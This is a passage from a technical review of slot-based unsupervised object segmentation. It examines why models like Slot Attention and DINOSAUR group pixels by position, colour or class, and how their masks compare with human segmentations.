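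They justify excluding the striped run because its reconstruction error on the training images was much higher, so anyone could have spotted it without labels. They also found that raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training helped avoid such failures. This suggests that stripes are a poor solution where training can get stuck early on, not the one it would normally reach on these images.

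A low reconstruction error doesn't rule out a division by position, though a high error may help to reveal one. Zhang and colleagues report that some of their Slot Attention runs failed to separate objects despite a low reconstruction error, and that the attention maps in those runs divided the image into regions "independent of the image content".

The clearest comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues, who took pairs of frames from CLEVRER, a collection of videos of simple moving solids. The second frame was the 16th of the video in one version and the 128th in the other. The slots from the first frame were the starting slots for the second. The number of objects rose by two or more in 9.5 per cent of the videos with the short gap and in 68.8 per cent with the long gap.

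The printed masks of ordinary Slot Attention follow objects with the short gap but regions with the long gap. The objects have the same plain surfaces in both versions, so texture can't explain the change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble with several new objects at once. Spare slots tend to become nearly identical, so they can't each take a different new object. Fixed regions avoid this problem because some slot already covers the place where each new object appears.

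These are the results for the long gap. The "same slot" column gives the percentage of objects that stayed in one slot across both frames. In the version with learned noise, the model adds random variation to the slots between frames to stop them from becoming identical.

| Model | Layout in the printed examples | FG-ARI | mIoU | Same slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | Regions | 69.6 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
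| Slot Attention with learned noise | Regions | 84.7 | 10.2 | 19.4 |
| Repeated normalisation | Objects | 82.9 | 7.0 | 26.8 |
| SA-MESH | Objects | 92.9 | 54.4 | 55.4 |

The two middle rows show that segmentation scores can miss a difference that is visible in the masks. The model whose printed masks follow regions has slightly higher FG-ARI and mIoU than the one whose masks follow objects. The regions probably benefit from the same effect as the rectangular blocks, which separate objects simply because the objects are in different places. The layouts come from a few printed examples and the scores are averages over five runs, so individual runs may differ.

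The percentage of objects that stay in the same slot ranks the models more sensibly. If a slot always covers the left side of the image, an object that rolls to the right has to change slots. But a low percentage doesn't prove that slots follow regions, because a model can find objects correctly and still put them in different slots from one frame to the next.

### Editing photographs to find the cause

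ClevrTex and a 2022 study of complex textures by Papa, Winther and Dittadi compare model designs on synthetic images. In the same year, Yang and Yang asked in *Promising or Elusive?* which properties of real images make the models fail. They used images from YCB (small household objects), ScanNet (indoor scenes) and COCO. They cropped the images to 128 by 128 pixels, kept two to six labelled objects in each and replaced everything else with a blank background.

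Four models were trained from scratch on about 10,000 images from each collection: MONet, IODINE, Slot Attention and AIR, an older model that describes each object with a box. All four did well on the synthetic images and failed on the real ones, even though the real images had blank backgrounds and so most of the clutter was gone.

To measure how the collections differed, Yang and Yang defined four quantities:

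- The colour gradient measures how much the brightness changes from pixel to pixel inside an object.
- Concavity measures how irregular an outline is. An object that fills 75 of the 100 pixels inside its tightest convex outline has a concavity of 0.25.
- Colour similarity compares the average colours of the objects in an image. It is 1 minus the average distance between them, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. Pure red and pure blue have a similarity of 0.18, while two browns that differ by 20 in each channel have a similarity of 0.92.
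- Shape variation measures how much the objects in an image differ in size, using the boxes around them.

The real images scored higher on all four. To find out which difference mattered, Yang and Yang edited the images to remove one difference at a time, then trained the models from scratch on each edited collection.

| Edit | Difference removed | Effect on the masks |
|---|---|---|
| Paint each object in its average colour | Patterns and shading inside objects | Large improvement in almost all models |
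| Fill in each object to a convex outline | Irregular outlines | Small improvement |
| Give each object a new, distinctive texture | Similar appearance of different objects | Large improvement in almost all models |
| Rescale objects to similar sizes | Differences in size | Clear improvement only in AIR |
| All four edits together | All of the above | About as good as on synthetic images |

The entry for size comes from the longer journal version, *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-World Single Images* (Yang and Yang, 2024), which added a fourth collection, MOVi-C, and measured splitting and merging. The 2022 paper described the effect of size more generally as a reasonable improvement. Both papers count a predicted mask as correct only if its IoU with an object is above 0.5, so a slot that covers a region is unlikely to get credit just because the region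 contains an object.

When each object is given a distinctive texture, the masks improve a lot, even though the objects still have strong patterns inside them. A pattern inside an object is evidently less of an obstacle if every object has a different one. But this doesn't show that the slots learned to follow texture. The new textures also moved the objects' average colours further apart, which is what the similarity measure registers, so the slots may have followed colour instead. Yang and Yang also used only six textures, and no image has more than six objects. A model could therefore do well by learning to recognise those six textures, which would be useless on images with other textures.

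A broader problem is that all of the edits use the labelled outlines. If an editor paints a man in a striped shirt and dark trousers in one average colour, the border between shirt and trousers disappears, and the outline of the whole man becomes the only edge. The edited image then contains the labelled answer, and a model can find it by colour alone. The improvement is strong evidence that models group by colour, but it doesn't show how a model could find the man in the original photograph.

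The four models didn't all depend on colour in the same way. MONet tended to split objects with several colours and merge objects with similar colours, and it gained more from distinctive textures than from flat colours. IODINE gained more from flat colours. Every edit improved Slot Attention, and those that changed colour improved it most. Yang and Yang suspect that it also responds to shape because its features come from both colours and coordinates. This fits the k-means example, but they didn't test it, which they could have done by, say, removing the coordinates.

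In the journal version, Yang and Yang link the type of error to the type of image. Slot Attention merged objects more on COCO and MOVi-C, where objects have similar colours, and split them more on YCB and ScanNet, where shapes are more complex. This pattern is plausible, but it covers only four collections. The paper also describes Slot Attention as prone to merging on all the collections it tested, so the contrast between the two pairs calls for some caution.

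When Yang and Yang restored the real backgrounds, Slot Attention and IODINE couldn't separate them from the objects. Giving the background a single colour, or a texture that contrasted with the objects, made the models much better at finding the background but did little to help them separate one object from another. Smoothing the background's outline hardly helped. A figure with a cleanly separated background is therefore weak evidence that the model can also separate the objects in front of it.

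Yang and Yang conclude that models of this type, which learn only from the pixels of the training images, can't practically find generic objects in single photographs. Models that reconstruct pretrained features do considerably better on photographs, so the result is best read as a limit of the older approach.

### How many slots there are

Colour, texture and position influence where the borders between slots run, but the number of slots limits how many groups the model can form. With too few slots, some objects have to share one, so the division can't match the labelled outlines. If there are too many, the model has to leave the extra slots empty or use them for something other than a whole object.

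Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that extra slots could stay empty or divide objects into parts, or that the whole model could switch to a fixed pattern of regions that does not depend on the image. In their experiments on CLEVR, precision was high while recall fell, which pointed to splitting. A coarse pattern of fixed regions would have lowered precision, because many regions would have contained pieces of two objects.

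High precision is weaker evidence against fixed regions when there are more slots, because very small regions cross fewer outlines. But the masks were also evidence against fixed regions, since the borders inside cubes ran between their sides rather than at arbitrary places. Light makes the sides differ in brightness, so such a split may well follow brightness rather than any notion of parts. Zimmermann and colleagues leave open whether the parts match those people would name.

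The same pattern appeared beyond CLEVR, with a video version of Slot Attention on three synthetic video datasets and with OSRT, a model that learns from several views of a scene. In each case, the scores were best with a moderate number of slots.

The number of slots used in training matters most. A model trained with about the right number can be given more afterwards with little harm, but removing slots lowers precision because objects then have to share them. A few extra slots during training are also tolerable in simple scenes. Locatello and colleagues found that using eleven slots instead of seven to train on CLEVR6 did only slight harm.

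When a picture shows one object split between slots, the model may be following colour or brightness inside the object, or it may have had more slots than it needed and divided the object at the nearest available border. Retraining with fewer slots can distinguish between the two. If the split disappears and no separate objects merge, the extra slots were the main cause.

### What the remedies reveal about the causes

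SA-MESH changes only the grouping step, in which the model assigns locations to slots, so it tests whether that step contributes to Slot Attention's failures. On ClevrTex, it raised the FG-ARI from 52.8 to 79.0 on the same textured images, so ordinary Slot Attention's failure there must be at least partly due to the grouping step, not just the textures. However, Zhang and colleagues note that SA-MESH often still divided the background into regions, and with an mIoU of 43.2, many of its masks could still fit badly.

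Another approach is to change the coordinates. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their position encoding is absolute, so moving an object changes its features even if it looks the same. They suggest relative positions as a possible extension. In *Invariant Slot Attention*, Biza and colleagues gave each slot its own coordinates, centred on the slot and scaled to its size. If $p_i$ is the position of a location, $c_j$ the centre of slot $j$ and $\sigma_j$ its spread, the relative position is

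$$r_{ij} = \frac{p_i - c_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

Suppose a slot's centre is 40 pixels from the left edge and its spread is 10 pixels. A part of the object at 50 pixels then has a relative position of (50 − 40)/10 = 1. If the object and slot both move 50 pixels to the right, that part is at 100 and the centre is at 90, so the relative position is still 1. With relative coordinates, the network therefore can't learn that a certain kind of slot belongs in a fixed place, such as the left side of the image. But a slot can still give more weight to locations near its own centre, and so cover a compact region.

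Objects often occupy one compact area, and building in this assumption would stop a slot from collecting every red patch in the image. If the assumption is too strong, however, it can make a model depend on size instead of colour, as it did with AIR. Because AIR describes objects with boxes, it often covered one large object with several boxes in Yang and Yang's experiments. Making all objects similar in size reduced this splitting, while removing the other three differences but keeping the differences in size hardly helped. AIR is from 2016 and differs from Slot Attention in many other ways, so a gentler preference for nearby locations may work better.

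Changing the training task can reduce how often a model splits one object across several slots, even if the grouping step stays the same. Zimmermann and colleagues trained versions of Slot Attention on scenes photographed from three viewpoints. The version trained to reconstruct the views it received split more objects as the number of slots rose. The versions trained to predict unseen views stayed fairly stable, and their recall dropped noticeably only with 48 slots, when five would have been enough for the scenes.

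Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that parts of an object never change independently between views, so the model gains nothing by separating them. This can't be the full explanation, because the objects in a still scene don't change independently either, since only the camera moves. Predicting a new view requires the model to represent depth and three-dimensional shape. This may make a whole cube easier to describe than its separate sides, but the experiment didn't test that.

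They also gave a video model the boxes around the objects in the first frame. This improved recall without affecting precision on simple synthetic videos, and improved both on the more complex MOVi-C. The boxes give the model information about the level of detail used in the labels. Some splitting therefore comes from a mismatch between the slots and the labels over what counts as an object, and a better grouping step could not resolve that mismatch from the image alone. The number of slots affected the results even when the model had the boxes.

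### Signs to look for in a figure

Several of these failures leave recognisable traces in a row of masks.

| Sign | Likely cause | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Borders in the same places in different images | Position | Shift or mirror the image and see whether the borders move with it |
| Stripes, blocks or wedges of similar size | Position | Compare with a simple grid that has as many blocks as the model has slots |
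| A border inside an object where its colour, pattern or shading changes | Appearance, perhaps with too many slots | Paint the object in one colour, then retrain with fewer slots |
| Separate objects of the same colour in one slot | Colour | Recolour one of them |
| A background divided into neat areas | Position, or spare slots | Check whether the division changes when the objects move |

When comparing images, the map's borders are more useful than its colours. The starting slots are random, so the slot for the top left corner may be green in one image and purple in the next even if the layout is identical. Running the same image with several random starts also helps, because a border that follows an object should mostly stay in place, whereas an arbitrary border through a plain background may move.

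These checks need some care because recolouring an object can produce an image unlike any in the training set, and mirroring changes the direction of the light. A changed mask is most convincing if the same edit leaves the other objects' masks unchanged. Editing a test image shows which cue a trained model uses. Yang and Yang instead retrained the models for each experiment, which shows which images a model of that design can learn to divide.

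The choice of images affects what the masks can show. If a red cube and a blue sphere sit well apart on a grey floor, grouping by colour, position or object gives the same result. More informative figures would show two touching objects of the same colour, one object with two colours, or a large patterned object beside a small plain one. If the slots still cover whole objects in such images, none of the simple cues explains the result on its own.

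## Do pretrained features make the masks more trustworthy?

The models that Yang and Yang tested learned from pixels alone and failed on photographs. DINOSAUR, which Seitzer and colleagues introduced in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, keeps the Slot Attention module but trains the slots to reconstruct the output of a vision transformer instead of pixels. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and computes a feature vector for each one. This one was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with DINO, a method that needs no labels. The masks improve a great deal, but it is harder to say how much of the improvement is due to the slots.

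### Why features are a better target than pixels

In the earlier example of two balls covered in a fine pattern of black and white squares, a flat-colour decoder had an error of 0.25 whether each slot took one ball or one side of both. If the pretrained network gives every patch of the first ball the features (1, 0) and every patch of the second ball (0, 1), whatever squares the patch contains, the error is zero with one ball per slot. If one slot instead takes both left halves and the other takes both right halves, each slot's best prediction is (0.5, 0.5), and the error is still 0.25 per number.

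Real features are messier, but the argument for DINOSAUR is similar. Seitzer and colleagues suggest that a model trained on pixels first learns to match colour statistics, which quickly lowers the error but finds objects only if they differ in colour. Self-supervised features vary less within an object, so colour and texture influence the grouping less.

Two of their experiments show that the reconstruction target matters more than the input features. In the first, they gave Slot Attention a pretrained DINO encoder but trained the model to reconstruct pixels. The masks were stripes, whether they froze the encoder or trained it further. In the second, they trained an ordinary convolutional encoder from scratch and had the slots reconstruct DINO features. This model's instance-level mBO on COCO was 27.9, against 27.7 for a model with a pretrained encoder and the same type of decoder. Pretrained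 input features were therefore neither sufficient nor necessary. DINO isn't essential either, since targets from three other self-supervised methods gave scores between 27.6 and 28.1.

Kakogeorgiou and colleagues use the same kind of target in SPOT but change the training in two ways. During training, DINOSAUR's transformer decoder receives the true features of all earlier patches, so towards the end of the image it can often predict the next patch from its neighbours and hardly needs the slots. SPOT's first change is therefore to pick one of nine patch orders at random for each training step. Eight run along rows or columns from different starting patches, and the ninth spirals out from the centre, so a patch that usually comes late sometimes comes early.

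The second change is self-training, in which a new model learns to make its attention masks agree with the decoder masks of a trained teacher model, which usually fit objects better. Compared with a model trained for equally long, self-training without the varied patch orders raised the mBO of the attention masks from 30.5 to 33.2 but lowered the mBO of the decoder masks from 32.3 to 30.1. With both changes, the attention masks scored 33.7 and the decoder masks 34.7.

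### The improvement on COCO

Later work has added smaller gains. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave SPOT an indicator of which patches belong to the foreground. *QASA* (Ouyang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of slots it uses from image to image. The last column of the table is the class-level score minus the instance-level score.

| Model on COCO | mBO, instances | mBO, classes | Difference |
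|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, trained on pixels | 17.2 | 19.2 | 2.0 |
| DINOSAUR, MLP decoder | 27.7 | 30.9 | 3.2 |
| DINOSAUR, transformer decoder | 32.3 | 38.8 | 6.5 |
| SPOT | 35.0 | 44.7 | 9.7 |
| SPOT with foreground indicator | 35.7 | 45.3 | 9.6 |
| QASA, MLP decoder | 33.6 | 36.5 | 2.9 |
| QASA, transformer decoder | 36.7 | 45.5 | 8.8 |

At instance level, DINOSAUR scores 15.1 points higher than pixel-trained Slot Attention, and the best later model adds another 4.4. Pixel-trained Slot Attention scored about the same as a grid of rectangles, so it is reasonable to credit pretrained features with making slot masks on photographs worth looking at.

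The smaller differences in the table need more careful reading. SPOT's 35.0 is for decoder masks averaged over all nine patch orders at test time, while Ouyang and colleagues score attention masks. SPOT's attention masks score 33.7, so QASA's lead on the same type of mask is 3.0 points, not 1.7.

Even 36.7 is not a high score. If a mask and an object have the same area, an IoU of 0.367 means that they overlap on only about 54 per cent of that area. The score is an average that includes many small objects that a coarse grid can hardly outline. DINOSAUR and SPOT also use only seven slots on COCO, where some photographs contain dozens of objects. The few large, well-covered objects in a typical figure are therefore not representative.

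### How much of the grouping was already in the features?

*Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) states that no model has yet learned from scratch both to divide natural images into parts and to represent those parts, and that the models that divide scenes well rely on frozen encoders trained on millions of images. A good mask from such a model depends on both the pretraining and the slots, and you can't tell from the picture how much each contributed.

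Clustering the features without any slots gives a simple estimate of how much they contribute. Seitzer and colleagues ran k-means on DINO features and scored the clusters as masks on MOVi-C and on the more crowded MOVi-E, which has 11 to 23 objects per scene.

| Method | MOVi-C, FG-ARI | MOVi-C, mBO | MOVi-E, FG-ARI | MOVi-E, mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, trained on pixels | 43.8 | 26.2 | 45.0 | 24.0 |
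| K-means on DINO features | 48.9 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| DINOSAUR, MLP decoder | 68.6 | 39.1 | 65.1 | 35.5 |

On MOVi-C, DINOSAUR improves on pixel-trained Slot Attention by 12.9 points of mBO and 24.8 points of FG-ARI. Plain clustering of the pretrained features achieves 12.3 of those mBO points but only 5.1 of the FG-ARI points. On the crowded MOVi-E scenes, the mBO of clustering is no better than that of pixel-trained Slot Attention. The features evidently make it easy to find regions that fit objects in the simpler scenes, while training the slots helps a lot in keeping many objects apart.

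The slots' learned parts seem to matter less on Pascal, where Joy and colleagues' grouping step with no learned components came within a point of full Slot Attention. The two results need not conflict, because many Pascal photographs show one large object, with little to separate.

Other methods find objects in DINO features without slots, and some are about as good as DINOSAUR. TokenCut, which applies a spectral transformation to the features before grouping them, correctly located at least one object in 72.1 per cent of Pascal images and 58.8 per cent of COCO images. The figures for DINOSAUR were 69.8 and 67.2 per cent. DINOSAUR proposes a box for every slot, and only one has to be correct, so some of its lead on COCO may come from proposing more boxes. STEGO, another method based on DINO features, reached an mIoU of 26.8 when dividing COCO images into 27 broad classes, against 24.0 for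 DINOSAUR.

Work on video goes further and uses the features to decide where slots should start. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*, score each patch $i$ by

$$S_i = L_i - \alpha\, G_i,$$

where $L_i$ is its average similarity to neighbouring patches, $G_i$ is its similarity to the average feature of the whole image, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for looking like the background. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a patch in the middle of a dog with $L = 0.90$ and $G = 0.30$ scores 0.75. A patch of sky may match its neighbours even better, say $L = 0.95$, but if $G$ is 0.80 it scores only 0.55. The best patch supplies the first slot's starting vector. The method then lowers the score of every patch that resembles it and picks the next one.

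They tried this in SlotContrast, a 2025 video model that normally runs three rounds of attention on the first frame and two on each later frame. With the new starting points, one round per frame was enough to raise the mBO on YouTube-VIS, a dataset of real videos, from 29.9 to 31.2. Much of the usual repeated attention therefore seems unnecessary if the starting points come from the features.

The full method, Grounded Correspondence, creates new slots in every frame and matches them to the previous ones by similarity, with no learned model of motion. FG-ARI rose from 68.9 to 75.7 on MOVi-E and by 15.7 points on MOVi-D, though the masks were slightly less sharp. On YouTube-VIS, the method scored lower than SlotContrast on both FG-ARI (33.1 against 36.3) and mBO (29.3 against 29.9).

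Li and colleagues take their results as evidence that the pretrained network has already encoded the objects. That is plausible, but extracting the objects still requires the right scale, which the experimenters chose here. When they averaged similarity over a radius of three patches instead of one on MOVi-E, FG-ARI fell from 75.7 to 49.5.

### Two sheep in one slot

Pretrained features remove one kind of confusion but make it more likely that one slot will cover two objects of the same kind. If both patterned balls were of the same kind, the network might give all their patches the features (1, 0), and a single slot could then reconstruct both without error. Two sheep in a field pose much the same problem, and the model can separate them only if the features carry information about position or individual appearance.

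The last column of the COCO table shows how common this is, because a slot that covers both sheep scores much better by class than by instance. Scoring by class adds about 3 points for the models with MLP decoders and between 6.5 and 9.7 points for those with transformer decoders. Seitzer and colleagues attribute the difference to the transformer decoder having access to the whole image and being more powerful.

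Between DINOSAUR and SPOT, the class-level score rose by 5.9 points and the instance-level score by only 2.7, so some of the progress on photographs is in outlining categories. This may be fine for a search engine finding pictures of sheep, but a robot that has to pick up one of two cups needs them in separate slots. A figure showing a dog beside a bicycle looks the same whether the model groups by object or by class, so photographs with two objects of the same class are much more informative.

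Object size also causes trouble. On KITTI, a collection of street scenes, DINOSAUR captured the large cars in the foreground but grouped many small, distant objects with houses. Its FG-ARI was 70.3, but its mBO, which counts a distant pedestrian as much as a nearby car, was only 19.4. The transformer decoder found no object groups on KITTI, and Seitzer and colleagues had to use the MLP decoder with slots of only 32 numbers. Capacity therefore still matters when the target is a pretrained feature.

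### One object over several slots

The opposite failure, splitting, also survives the change of target. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, address the case where several slots attend to the same region. They measure how far the attention masks of slots $j$ and $k$ overlap by a soft version of IoU,

$$O_{jk} = \frac{R_{jk}}{\sum_i a_{ij} + \sum_i a_{ik} - R_{jk}}, \qquad R_{jk} = \sum_i a_{ij}\, a_{ik},$$

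where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight of slot $j$ at patch $i$. If the overlap is above a threshold, they replace the pair with one slot. Its vector is an average weighted by how much attention each slot had in total, so slots with totals of 60 and 20 patches would contribute three quarters and one quarter. The process repeats until no pair overlaps enough.

Slot merging mainly repairs splits in which two slots share the same patches. If two slots each have half the weight on every patch of a dog, their overlap is 0.25/0.75, or one third, which is the highest possible value because the weights at a patch can't add up to more than one. But if one slot has all the weight on the front of the dog and the other has all the weight on the back, the overlap is zero and the method leaves them separate. Merging them would require some other signal that the two halves belong together. An argmax picture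 can show the dog in two colours in either case.

Adding merging to DINOSAUR during training raised the instance-level mBO from 44.0 to 47.8 on Pascal and from 42.4 to 48.4 on MOVi-C. On COCO, the class-level mBO rose from 38.8 to 42.8. These baselines come from earlier papers, and the merging models start with one more slot than the original DINOSAUR models, so merging may not account for all of the gain. A comparison on Pascal is more telling. Switching off slots without combining their contents gave a class-level mBO of 51.2, the same as the baseline, while merging gave 55.3.

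Chatzisavvas and colleagues also edited scenes with SlotDiffusion. When they deleted an object's slot from the original model, parts of the object remained because other slots contained some of it. After merging, deleting the slot removed the whole object. They show this in selected examples, but it is the right kind of test because it checks what happens to the object, not only how its mask looks.

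QASA gives the model more slots than most images need, up to 33 on COCO, and selects a subset for reconstruction during training. A slot's quality is the share of its attention that falls on patches where it has the highest weight of all slots. For example, if a slot has the highest weight on ten patches, at 0.9 each, and a weight of 0.05 on each of 100 others, its quality is 9/14, or about 0.64.

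The selection adds slots in order of quality until those chosen hold at least half the weight on 80 per cent of the patches. It skips any slot whose attention falls mostly on patches already covered. At test time there is no selection, and all the slots compete for every patch.

Choosing the right slots matters far more than having many. With no selection, the instance-level mBO on COCO was 25.5. Selecting for coverage alone gave 25.3, adding the quality criterion raised it to 35.0, and skipping redundant slots raised it to 36.7. On the synthetic datasets, QASA scored slightly lower than SPOT, with 46.9 against 47.3 on MOVi-C and 39.1 against 40.1 on MOVi-E. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the number of objects varies less there, so a well-chosen fixed number of slots is harder to beat.

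They also trained small networks to predict each object's class from its slot. With a network of one hidden layer, accuracy was 59.6 per cent for QASA and 49.3 per cent for the best earlier model in the comparison, so the gain extends to the slots as well as the masks.

Quality in this sense measures only how concentrated the attention is. A slot with all the weight on five sheep, and none elsewhere, has a perfect quality of 1. This fits the COCO results, where QASA with a transformer decoder still scores 8.8 points higher at the class level than at the instance level.

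### If masks are the goal, why use slots?

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that the problem of dividing an image into objects is now largely solved, though not by slots. They compared slot models with two segmentation models, HQES and Segment Anything (SAM), which learn from images with outlined objects. FT-DINOSAUR, a version of DINOSAUR that also adapts its encoder, may have been fine-tuned on MOVi-E. None of the other models in the table below was trained on it.

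| Model on MOVi-E | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the slot models, which do better when trained on MOVi-E. DINOSAUR's mBO was 35.5 when Seitzer and colleagues trained it there, and SPOT with slot merging reaches 41.4. But HQES is still more than 20 points ahead without training on MOVi-E. It was also trained on only about 151,000 images, compared with 11 million for SAM, so its advantage doesn't depend on an enormous dataset.

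The segmentation models do have outlines to learn from. Slot models are a test of whether a division into objects can arise without anyone marking the objects, so their high scores would be interesting even if a supervised model scored higher. This defence is weaker for DINOSAUR than for the original Slot Attention, because DINOSAUR's features were learned from ImageNet, whose photographs people collected to show particular kinds of thing. No one drew outlines, but the choice of photographs may have taught the network something about objects.

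Rubinstein and colleagues themselves make another reply, that masks were never the whole aim. They say the field's goals include better generalisation to unfamiliar images, learning from fewer examples, finding causal structure and understanding human perception, and they criticise it for measuring progress mostly by object discovery. They also report a consistent lack of evidence that object-centric models learn from fewer examples or help to identify causal mechanisms.

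Their own experiment tests one of these goals, classifying an object correctly when its background is misleading. They cut out each masked region, pass it to an ordinary image classifier and keep the answer for the region that seems to be the main object. On a set of ImageNet-D images with unusual backgrounds, accuracy was 78.5 per cent with HQES masks and 71.5 per cent with FT-DINOSAUR masks. Choosing the right region remains difficult, and one of their two selection methods uses the correct label, which a working system wouldn't have. But separating objects was useful here without any slots, so a slot model needs a demonstrated advantage beyond separating objects.

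*Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* takes the division of labour further by taking masks as given during training and studying only how to learn good object representations from few images. If that approach works well, clean masks will be an input to object-centric learning, so evidence that the learning succeeded will have to come from what the representations can be used for.

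## Do the masks match what people see as objects?

Readers who recognise the objects in a slot picture are comparing the masks with their own idea of how the scene divides. A segmentation score compares the masks with reference masks, which annotators drew by the rules of one dataset. Finding out how people in general divide an image requires an experiment that asks many of them the same question. These three standards are easy to confuse because they match for a few separate cubes on a plain floor.

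A reader's judgment, a COCO score and people's answers in an experiment can differ for a photograph of a rider on a horse. A reader would probably accept one mask over both as readily as a separate mask for each. COCO labels people and horses separately, so a slot that covers both lowers the model's score. People in an experiment might see one object or two, depending on what the experimenter asked.

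The reader's impression is the weakest standard, because it depends on which pictures the reader sees. Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues (2001) complained in *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images* that researchers typically showed a few results and pointed out why they "look good", so nobody could tell whether these were typical results or the best ones. Slot papers now also report scores, but most of these scores treat a single set of reference masks as correct.

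### How far people agree

Martin and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, asked people to divide photographs into pieces and gave them deliberately vague instructions. Each piece was to be "a distinguished thing", the pieces were to be about equally important, and anything between 2 and 20 pieces was reasonable. In the first version of the collection, ten people produced 150 segmentations of 50 images. One person's segmentation of an image could have ten times as many pieces as another's.

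Much of this variation may be in the level of detail. Martin and colleagues suppose that a person sees an image as a tree of pieces within pieces, and that two people with the same tree may stop at different depths. They therefore wanted an error measure that ignores such differences. Write $R(S,p)$ for the piece that contains pixel $p$ in segmentation $S$. The error at that pixel is the share of one person's piece that lies outside the other person's:

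$$E(S_1,S_2,p) = \frac{|R(S_1,p)\setminus R(S_2,p)|}{|R(S_1,p)|}.$$

$E$ is zero if the first piece lies inside the second. The global consistency error (GCE) averages $E$ over the image in each direction and keeps the smaller average, so it is zero only if the same person has the finer division everywhere. The local consistency error (LCE) keeps the smaller value at each pixel, so it can be zero even if one person has the finer division in one part of the image and the other has it elsewhere.

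Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each divide the same 200-pixel picture of a horse and rider. The rider covers 20 pixels, the horse 60 and the background 120. Ann marks the horse and rider as one piece and the background as another. Ben separates the rider from the horse. Cara keeps the horse and rider together but splits the background into field and sky, with 60 pixels each.

| Pair | GCE | LCE |
|---|---|---|
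| Ann and Ben | 0 | 0 |
| Ann and Cara | 0 | 0 |
| Ben and Cara | 0.15 | 0 |

The usual slot scores are much harsher on the difference between Ann's and Ben's drawings, even though the two may see the scene in exactly the same way. If Ben's drawing supplies the reference masks and a model divides the picture as Ann did, FG-ARI is 0 and mBO is 0.50. With the roles reversed, FG-ARI is still 0 and mBO is 0.75.

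The Berkeley results suggest that people agree well when the measure doesn't count differences in detail. Martin and colleagues compared all pairs of segmentations and tested Normalized Cuts, an algorithm that divides an image by cutting weak links in a network of similar pixels. They set it to produce as many pieces as each person had.

| Segmentations compared | Mean GCE | Mean LCE |
|---|---|---|
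| Two people, same image | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Algorithm and person, same image | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Two people, different images | 0.39 | 0.30 |

The paper's caption lists the last row's two values in an order that would make LCE the larger, which the definitions rule out. The last row is a baseline, since segmentations of unrelated images should agree only by accident. The first row is a realistic target for the algorithm. Slot papers usually don't report such a figure, so a reader can't tell how far below 100 a second person would score on the same photographs.

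Tolerant measures can't simply replace ARI and mBO, though. Both errors are zero if one slot covers the whole image, because every other division refines it, and also if every pixel has its own piece. This is why Martin and colleagues matched the number of pieces. Researchers could do the same with a slot model, but they might have to retrain it for each number of slots.

Vacher, Launay and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring uncertainty in human visual segmentation*, point out that people outlining by hand may draw smoother borders than they see, because smooth hand movements take less effort than jagged ones. Existing collections of hand-drawn outlines also set no time limit and don't show how much one person's outlines would vary from day to day.

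Vacher and colleagues replaced drawing with many small questions. A participant looks at an image for three seconds, and then sees two dots on it again and again, each time in new places, and reports whether both are in the same segment. From the answers, the researchers reconstruct a map that gives each location $i$ a probability $p_i[k]$ of belonging to segment $k$. The probability that a person puts two locations together is then

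$$p_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_i[k]\,p_j[k].$$

If two patches each belong to the horse with probability 0.9 and to the rider with probability 0.1, the formula gives 0.82. If one of them instead lies where the rider's leg meets the saddle, and has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the formula gives 0.5. The map therefore shows uncertainty as well as borders, which a single reference mask can't do.

This method requires many questions. For eight photographs cropped from the Berkeley collection, Vacher and colleagues used a 16 by 16 grid of locations and asked 1,024 questions per photograph, divided among eight people, so the maps describe the group rather than any one person. *A Multimodal Framework for Understanding Perceptual Segmentation of Natural Scenes In Autism* reconstructs maps for single participants and reports that the places where people were unsure were qualitatively consistent between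 individuals. A slot model could in principle be unsure in the same places.

### Is a rider on a horse one object?

Annotators can settle such cases by adopting a definition of an object, but the score then depends on that definition. In the video dataset DAVIS2017, the original annotators labelled a person and the motorbike under them as two objects because they belong to different categories. *Segmenting Moving Objects via an Object-Centric Layered Representation* (2022) relabels the pair as one object, to test methods that use only motion. Under its rule, things count as one object if they appear connected throughout the video and move in the same way. A slot that covers both the person and the motorbike is therefore correct only under the new labels.

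Developmental psychology also has a definition of objects based on movement. Elizabeth Spelke and others showed that infants in their first months divide what they see into bounded units that move as wholes. In *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) apply this to images and define a Spelke segment as a group of pixels that move together when something pushes the object. By this definition, the logo on a bottle and the lens of a camera aren't objects, although the segmentation model SAM often gives each its own mask.

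The definition is easier to apply to a logo than to a rider. A horse and rider move together while the rider is mounted and separately once the rider gets off. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) therefore treats moving together as a matter of degree, based on how often two parts of a scene would do so across many situations. If a horse's head and body moved together in 99 of 100 videos, and horse and rider in 80, the rider would be a looser part of the group than the head. But someone still has to choose a threshold to turn these numbers into masks, and the rider would share the horse's mask at a threshold of 75 but not at 90.

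A similar difficulty arises when a robot picks things up. *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference* (2022) trains a network called EISEN on videos of a robot arm moving objects. Some objects, such as a lid, move only when something else moves them, so whenever the lid moves, the arm moves with it. EISEN has to use what it has already learned about arms to separate the two.

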